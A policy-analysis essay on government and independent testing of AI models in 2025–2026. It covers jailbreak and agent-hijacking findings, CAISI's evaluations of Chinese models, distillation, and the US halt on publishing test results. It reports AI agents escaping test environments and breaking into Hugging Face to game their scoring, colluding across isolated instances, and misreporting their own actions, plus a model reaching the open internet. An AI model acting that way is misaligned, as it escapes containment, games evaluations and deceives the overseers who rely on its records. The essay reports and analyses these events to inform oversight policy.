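Google has also reduced one penalty, in response to angry software developers rather than safety researchers. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, reports that people who break the rules of Google's Antigravity coding tool will now lose access only to the tool, not to their whole Google account. A researcher who tests the tool's safeguards no longer risks losing years of email, but may still lose access to the tool.

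## What outside tests of AI models found, and what rivals gained from access, 2025 to 2026

The case for openness depends on outsiders finding faults that the builders missed, and the case for restriction depends on rivals gaining something from the outsiders' access or publications. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence about faults in AI models and about what Chinese companies had taken from American ones, but hardly any connecting the two.

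### Attacks on safeguards

UK AISI tests a model's safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which get the model to answer a whole range of forbidden requests. It studied more than 30 advanced systems between November 2023 and late 2025, and according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

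Some safeguards became much harder to break. UK AISI reported that an expert using an already public trick needed ten minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse. A model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new kind of attack. This comparison covers only two models, which UK AISI didn't name, in the area that developers defend best. More capable models were not generally safer. In data from a public hacking competition, differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack. UK AISI concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

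Outside testers can show developers where their systems need work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws, but at first thought that OpenAI's other defences made them useless to an attacker. Then it combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

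OpenAI's own staff had a chance to find these flaws before the product was released. CAISI succeeded partly because its team knew both ordinary computer security and AI, which supports the argument that outsiders bring different expertise.

In May 2025, UK AISI began working with OpenAI on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, retraining some of its filters and correcting settings that had let harmful material through unchecked. By the end, UK AISI could still find universal attacks, but developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

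For these tests OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers lack these advantages, so they might never have found some of the weaknesses. The same access would be very useful to a spy, which is a fair reason to choose testers carefully.

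This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in publicising a success, but Anthropic had a similar experience. According to CyberScoop, government testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of patching it.

Repairs were less convincing in 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every cyber request OpenAI had flagged as malicious. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of pre-launch testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI documentation cited by the security company Penligent. OpenAI blocked the attacks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected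 more testing to turn up similar ones.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Some of that search may have come after the outside tests, but those tests were evidently still needed.

Eric Rescorla argued against searching for software flaws because removing one of many hardly helps, and his objection applies to jailbreaks too. A fix for a jailbreak may block only one way of phrasing an attack, whereas a software patch usually closes a hole for good. But a developer can train and test its models against a long list of successful attacks. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, its later model Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the testers' reports contributed. Known attacks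 are also an easier test than an attacker who invents new ones.

People without privileged access also find jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that one of its writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. According to the article, such researchers lack good ways to report what they find. It also says that an alleged cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. A company that could lose a product this way has a strong reason to fix faults quickly, but also to hope that nobody looks for them.

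Outside tests can also cause trouble. On 3 August 2026 UK AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted targets during a hacking exercise. It counted 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest a model from another company. UK AISI had given the models live internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. A government that tested in secret would run the same risk, so this supports better containment more than it supports keeping outsiders away.

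### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than about American ones. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks.

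In CAISI's security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and gave away passwords in a simulated environment. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

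DeepSeek could easily have tried a common jailbreaking technique itself, so it may well have known about the weakness and decided that fixing it wasn't worth the money. In that case, CAISI gave customers useful information that DeepSeek hadn't given them, but it didn't find a fault that DeepSeek had missed.

CAISI was hardly a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor. The announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates." But outsiders could check most of the work because some of the benchmarks were public and anyone could download the models.

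CAISI (2026) was more careful about this problem in the next large evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, a set of difficult science questions, and got the same score, so it probably had not set the model up badly.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. On science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a private CAISI benchmark, in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. The difference could mean that DeepSeek had trained on public test questions, or only that it had reported the tests that suited it, and CAISI's results don't show which.

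To combine scores from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts ability into points, and 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were roughly 14 times higher. The method simplifies by treating ability as a single quantity, although V4 Pro was close to the American models in mathematics and far behind them in cyber tasks.

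CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI considered most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had reported that a comparable American model was 35 percent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best. Publishing this reversal gives readers more reason to trust the agency, even if its minister prefers results that favour American models.

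In July 2026, despite the halt to CAISI's reports the month before, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on two kinds of task. In one, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

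The other task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks a month earlier. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

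Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores compare the models' abilities, not how easily an ordinary criminal could get each one to help. The simulated network had no defenders, and the institutes could run only some tests through the setup Moonshot offered for Kimi K3. They called the results preliminary, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on the Chrome tasks.

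### The investigation at OpenAI

The most important fault of 2026 was discovered without a planned outside test. In July, OpenAI was running AI agents on a set of hacking problems when some of the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing platform. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's report. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

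Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI had also missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI then invited the evaluation group METR to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

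METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, so that they could get credit for answers they had obtained improperly. Many people had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers. A company that guarded only its answer keys would not remove the main reason for such an attack.

METR also found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. At least 7 percent of the records METR studied contained actions that the agents had deliberately misreported. The examples it found were small experiments, but companies rely on such records to monitor their models. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions given to the agents. METR described the instructions in general terms and confirmed that they prohibited the shortcuts the agents took.

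OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repetition. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted the removal.

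METR first received about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR objected that these were incomplete and asked for more. OpenAI then invited the team back twice and supplied about 1,200 records chosen by a simpler rule, some of which overlapped with the earlier set. METR substantially revised its report as a result, though a less cooperative company could have refused the request.

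METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The records were too long for anyone to read in six days on site, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did much of the analysis. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and admitted that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the model.

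METR acknowledged that a harsh report "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" next time, and that this concern affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stood by its conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on developers for access has a reason to soften its criticism.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

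Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he had been dismissed for how he did it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI models can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

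OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was a real secret. A company is entitled to protect its training methods, even from people with good intentions. But METR had relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand the records it received. If staff now think a misjudged conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will learn less from the next investigation, whatever the three researchers did. In their letter, the dismissed researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

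### What Chinese companies took

The best-documented way Chinese companies have gained from American models is distillation, or training on the models' outputs. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) described in April how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported large distillation efforts from China. Helen Toner heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and was on OpenAI's board until 2023. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary busy customers.

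On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). During talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. They had a point, because American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics distil other people's. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build a competitor.

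People disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese progress in AI. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Toner also doubted that it was the main factor. Distillation supplies training data and can shorten some stages of development, but a company still needs chips, engineers and a working method for training a large model. She warned against policies that assume Chinese progress rests only on theft.

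The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at developing cyberattacks, which may show one of the method's limits. A plausible reason is that American models usually refuse to write such attacks for customers, so a rival can't collect many examples to train on. This is only a hypothesis, and Moonshot may simply have worked less on cyber tasks.

Theft can provide things that distillation can't, including model weights, which Toner considered the most valuable target. In January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding, the former Google employee charged in 2024, guilty of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training material to leading American laboratories. Toner did not attribute that theft to China, but much of the data could help anyone train a model.

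Rivals can also acquire ideas without stealing them. Toner observed that an important training secret may fit in a single sentence and often leaves a company when a researcher changes jobs. Rivals can read published papers and download American open-weight models, as the Chinese military has done. Nobody has measured how much each of these routes contributes, but none of them requires an outside safety test.

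### Whether published tests helped rivals

None of these documented gains came from a published evaluation. The companies that distilled American models used ordinary customer accounts, Ding was an employee, and the hackers targeted internal files. Toner found little overlap between the information that governments and the public most need, such as test results and developers' reasons for thinking a model safe, and the trade secrets that rivals most want.

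This evidence is weaker than it looks, because outsiders would not see what a rival gained from reading a report. An engineer in Beijing who learns from UK AISI that a model can complete a long cyberattack may persuade his managers to fund the same research, and nobody in Washington would know. But AI companies already announce their models' abilities, usually on the day of release and with figures chosen to favour the model. A government report published at the same time gives a rival little more than a more reliable figure.

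The detail in a report matters more. UK AISI withholds its most dangerous test tasks, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name the models whose safeguards it timed. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited METR to thirty quotations from its agents' reasoning. OpenAI had a real secret to protect, because a model's raw reasoning is useful to a competitor for training. But thirty short extracts are too few to be of any use for that, compared with the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic described.

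Publication did cause one clear harm, although no foreign rival was involved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the published paper describing their hacking test and used it to guess how the scoring worked. Their guess was partly wrong, but it shaped most of what they did. This supports hiding a test's scoring method from the models that will take it, but publishing the results would not have caused this harm.

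### How far behind the Chinese models are

The gap between American and Chinese models has probably narrowed while testing increased, as it should have if published tests had noticeably helped China catch up. But estimates of the gap differ so much that it is a poor way to look for the effect of a few reports.

| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own test results, according to CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | about 2 months |
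| House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats | Chinese and American frontier models, August 2026 | potentially 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI, from other groups' data | open-weight and closed models, 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | about 8 months |

The shorter political estimate comes from a letter to the commerce secretary by Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published it in August, after the release of Kimi K3. The letter cites unnamed experts. Khanna was arguing that CAISI urgently needed a permanent director, so he had no reason to choose a reassuring figure.

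The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are the most instructive because they describe the same model in the same month. America's lead had almost disappeared according to the maker's tests, but was still most of a year according to CAISI's. A government that wants to know how long secrecy delays its rivals needs independent tests, though they don't have to be published.

The lag also varies by skill. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model it had tested earlier, with cyber tasks and mathematics among its weak areas. UK AISI later tested the cyber abilities of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on narrow tasks and long simulated attacks. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, it concluded that their gap with the best closed models had narrowed during 2026. Jack Clark is a co-founder of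 Anthropic, which sells closed models. Kimi K3 then beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models.

All these comparisons use released models. American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones, so the full gap is probably larger. The leading companies have published much less about their methods since 2023, yet UK AISI found that open models gained on closed ones over the following two years. Secrecy about methods therefore hasn't produced a growing lead, at least among released models, though it may have kept the lead from shrinking faster.

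### Foreign tests and Chinese models

China is unusually open abroad while keeping tight control at home. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release model weights that any foreign laboratory can examine. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented, without needing anyone's permission. It had less freedom with Kimi K3, which it tested before Moonshot released the weights. In August, after the release, an outside researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. Khanna's letter quotes the researcher's view that the model lacked guardrails to prevent this.

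Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese researchers publish a good deal about technical weaknesses in models, but one who publicly tested how a Chinese model handles criticism of the Communist Party would be taking a serious risk. China's rules on software flaws also discourage people from discussing security faults before a fix exists. Foreigners are therefore the most likely to publish some of the faults in Chinese models.

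CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is a fault for foreign users, but Chinese regulators may require it, so foreign criticism is unlikely to remove it from the version sold in China. Users abroad can retrain an open model to answer differently.

Foreign reports are also unlikely to fix models' vulnerability to jailbreaks. UK AISI points out that anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its training to refuse requests and switch off any separate filters. A developer of open models may see little reason to spend months strengthening safeguards that users can remove in an afternoon. The results for Kimi K3 fit this explanation. Its safeguards did nothing to stop the testers, ten months after CAISI had criticised DeepSeek's. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is a different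 company from DeepSeek but had surely read CAISI's report.

Resistance to hijacking is more promising because it protects the model's users, who have no wish to remove it. A business choosing software for its agents would care about a hijacking rate 12 times as high. CAISI in effect gave DeepSeek a free security audit. DeepSeek can't repair downloaded copies, but it can train the next version to resist hijacking better. CAISI's report on V4 Pro covered only ability and cost, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has done so.

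There is little sign that the published faults drove users away. CAISI itself reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. But downloads are free, and they are weak evidence of what banks or governments chose for important work. Some of them may have bought an American model after reading CAISI's findings.

Open weights also have the practical advantages that CSIS saw for the Pentagon, such as freedom from a single supplier. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder. For many buyers, these advantages and a low price evidently outweigh a bad security report. The reports may still hurt Chinese companies among buyers who care most about security, and a company that wanted those buyers would have to fix the problems CAISI found.

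## The United States stops publishing its tests of AI models, June to November 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would expand its work "in the public interest at a critical moment". Five weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test reports.

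The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency. Because the agreements promised no reports, officials could end the reports with an instruction, without changing a contract.

### Executive Order 14409

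President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials.

They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and help the government choose those partners. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

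Ten days later, the Commerce Department nevertheless restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its export-control bureau gave the company 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by an American non-profit group, notes that the bureau had never used this power to control access to an AI model. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. While they were in force, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted. Developers might reasonably have questioned how voluntary the framework would be after these interventions.

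The order does not mention CAISI or direct anyone to stop publishing. It gives NIST only a consulting role, and it allows agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". In a letter, Senator Ted Budd took this to mean that the NSA director decides what to share (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The wording is ambiguous and may let the director decide only which models are covered.

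The instruction to CAISI came separately, and Gizmodo's summary of the Journal report names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave it. The Journal considered the executive order a win for Cairncross and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Rivalry between agencies may therefore explain part of the decision.

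### What stopped and what continued

| Activity | After the June instruction |
|---|---|
| Testing models inside the government | expected to continue, according to the Journal |
| Telling developers about faults | no reported change |
| Publishing reports on model tests | stopped, except for a joint assessment with UK AISI in July |
| Publishing findings on Chinese propaganda in models | already absent from the May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
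| Keeping details of the testing agreements public | CAISI reportedly removed documents about them |

The administration hasn't publicly explained why it allowed the July assessment of Kimi K3. Perhaps officials didn't want to delay a British partner, or saw no harm in publishing test results for a foreign model.

The propaganda findings seem to have disappeared for a different reason. CAISI had already left them out of its DeepSeek report on 1 May, more than a month before the Journal's story. It may have stopped running those tests, or run them and not published the results. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about CAISI's "recent cessation" of publishing the findings. In the letter, which Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published, Khanna pointed out that the administration had told CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to publish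 such findings "as appropriate".

Most of CAISI's published evaluations were of Chinese models. When it found flaws in American models, the developer usually told the public, as OpenAI did with the ChatGPT Agent flaws it fixed within a day. The halt therefore mainly stopped reports on models that Beijing can easily test itself, where the case for secrecy is weakest. It also ruled out any fuller reports on American models that CAISI might have written under its new agreements.

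The Journal described the halt as a pause while officials put the order into effect. The order's last fixed deadline passed on 1 August, but in November the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing its research. The administration has not announced a date for ending or reviewing the halt. By contrast, patent secrecy orders and the software flaws that agencies keep secret come up for review every year.

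### The withheld framework

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the testing framework was complete. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

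People briefed on White House meetings held the next day described parts of it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but leaves out open models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects other reported details. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the 30-day review. During that time the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logged access, and even the developer's employees would have limited access.

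The White House had let selected companies suggest changes to a draft. It showed them the final text but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The article also reports that the final text had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. OpenAI's unreleased agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks before the White House completed the text.

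The executive order also provided for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share and repair software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE without naming the participants or publishing their terms. The information sharing depended on companies' legal protections, which were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official said that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Because the terms were unpublished, Congress had to debate those protections without seeing how the clearinghouse worked.

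### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It asked for the same records on GOLD EAGLE, but not for the classified benchmark or the threshold. The national cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, asking for the records by the end of the month because new models would keep passing through the review.

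The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the cyber director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. American law lets agencies withhold some unclassified records, so the refusal may have been lawful. But the refusal makes it less likely that limited staff alone caused the delay.

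### Who runs CAISI

CAISI has had little stable leadership in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was removed in April, four days after he became director. Khanna wrote that many people blamed his removal on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since done both jobs.

By November the renamed unit, CAISSI, still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics in the AP report, which ABC News carried on 8 November, feared that the White House would alter or soften findings that the AI industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence, and perhaps more money than its $10 million a year.

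Reporting to the White House may make it easier for CAISI to get a developer's attention, but harder to publish results that embarrass the president's allies. This reporting arrangement is informal, so outsiders can't tell who may overrule CAISI's scientists.

The White House answered the Associated Press's questions with a general statement about its new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

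### Reasons for secrecy

Officials have said very little publicly about why they stopped the reports or withheld the framework. When the Journal asked about the halt, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The White House did not tell Semafor why it kept the framework private. Fortune (2026) could not tell whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid advice from outside experts or something else.

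The executive order gives official reasons for two related measures. Early access for trusted partners is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Nondisclosure rules protect what developers show the government, in line with the order's aim of guarding American intellectual property against theft. These are good reasons to keep a developer's secrets, but they don't justify the government hiding its own rules. Most of the other arguments come from journalists and commentators.

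According to the Journal, the halt came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A criminal might learn from a test report which model to try, and a foreign laboratory might learn which abilities were achievable. Some critics accept part of this argument. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a Cato Institute article, Londoño (2026) would restrict only the details that could help a cyberattacker, and sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

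Senator Budd praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let the agency work with CAISI. The NSA could then keep the most dangerous cyber findings secret while CAISI published the rest. Someone would still have to decide which findings to keep secret, and an official worried about blame will usually choose secrecy.

Another possible reason for classifying the benchmark is that developers can prepare for a test they know about. If, hypothetically, a score of 60 on a cyber test triggered a government review, a developer might train its model to score 59. The executive order doesn't give this reason, but it is a good one for hiding the questions and perhaps the threshold.

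The risk of cheating is a poor reason to withhold the framework, because the developers are the ones with a motive to cheat, and the White House has shown the final text to several of them. Independent researchers can't read it, even though they have no models to get through the review.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where the government runs crash tests and publishes the results. Designing a car to pass a known crash test usually makes it safer, but training an AI model for a known cyber test may only teach it to hide an ability. The comparison therefore supports publishing the results of AI tests more than it supports publishing the questions.

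Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, wrote that the real purpose of the framework was to give the government "a head start on what's coming". That could help the government both attack other countries' computers and defend its own, and it would want to keep what it learned private. A presidential memorandum of 5 June fits this view, since it called for making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff.

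Most of this head start ends when the developer releases the model, because anyone with an account can then test it. An agency might find a method of attack that other users miss for longer, and could keep it secret. But for most results, the argument would justify only a short delay before CAISI could publish them. It doesn't apply to Chinese models already available for download.

Albergotti also doubted that the government had much to hide, since nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. Publishing the results of immature tests could give people false confidence. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, raised a similar concern about open models in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Users can modify an open model within days of its release, so a government test of the original might give later versions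 a "misleading government-approved glow".

But if the tests are immature, they need more outside criticism. Londoño argues that without the criteria, nobody can check whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound. Oktenli supports the exemption for open models but still wants the government to publish the categories of capability that concern it, while keeping the benchmark's details classified.

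### Other objections

Khanna worried most about what the country would no longer learn about Chinese models. He quoted the editor of the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, who had described AI as an "action tool" for spreading the party's message to foreign audiences. He argued that CAISI's silence about such manipulation left a critical gap in the American government's assessments.

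The gap is mainly in what the public knows, because officials could still run the tests and read the results. Businesses, schools and foreign governments considering a cheap Chinese model can't see those results. Some could pay for their own tests, but few would have reason to trust tests run by a competitor. If the US government wants them to choose American models, it has given up an inexpensive way to persuade them.

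Secrecy about the rules also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats companies fairly. Earlier in 2026, the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. It then removed a former Anthropic researcher from CAISI and suspended two Anthropic models. The suspension may well have been justified, since the government was responding to an alleged jailbreak, and OpenAI's new models soon faced restrictions too. Outsiders cannot compare the two cases without knowing the standard officials applied. Londoño points out that the same doubt applies to approvals.

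Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* argues that a few large developers can now adapt to standards that their smaller competitors have never seen. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. If they didn't, the secrecy would be self-defeating, because the government can warn privately about a dangerous model only if its developer lets officials test it.

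Supporters and opponents of strict AI regulation both objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," as Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Chris McGuire, who works on China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling". Their agreement shows that the objection isn't partisan, but none of them had seen the framework, which may be more sensible than they feared.

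The critics' point about trust matters for a country's technological position if it changes which products people adopt. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), allied governments outside the process have to guess how the United States will judge the models their citizens use. The White House hasn't disclosed whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner. A foreign bank that lost access to Claude in June with almost no warning might want to know when that could happen again. A published standard wouldn't prevent another suspension, but it would help the bank estimate the risk.

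### What Britain still publishes

UK AISI has continued to publish some of its results. Besides the joint assessment of Kimi K3, it reported in the summer of 2026 that agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its security tests. The public learned about these faults in leading American models from a British agency while its American counterpart was publishing almost nothing.

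UK AISI withholds particular details but still publishes its findings, which is similar to what Budd and Londoño want the US government to do. It also has a much larger budget than CAISI, so it would probably publish more even if CAISI were free to do the same.

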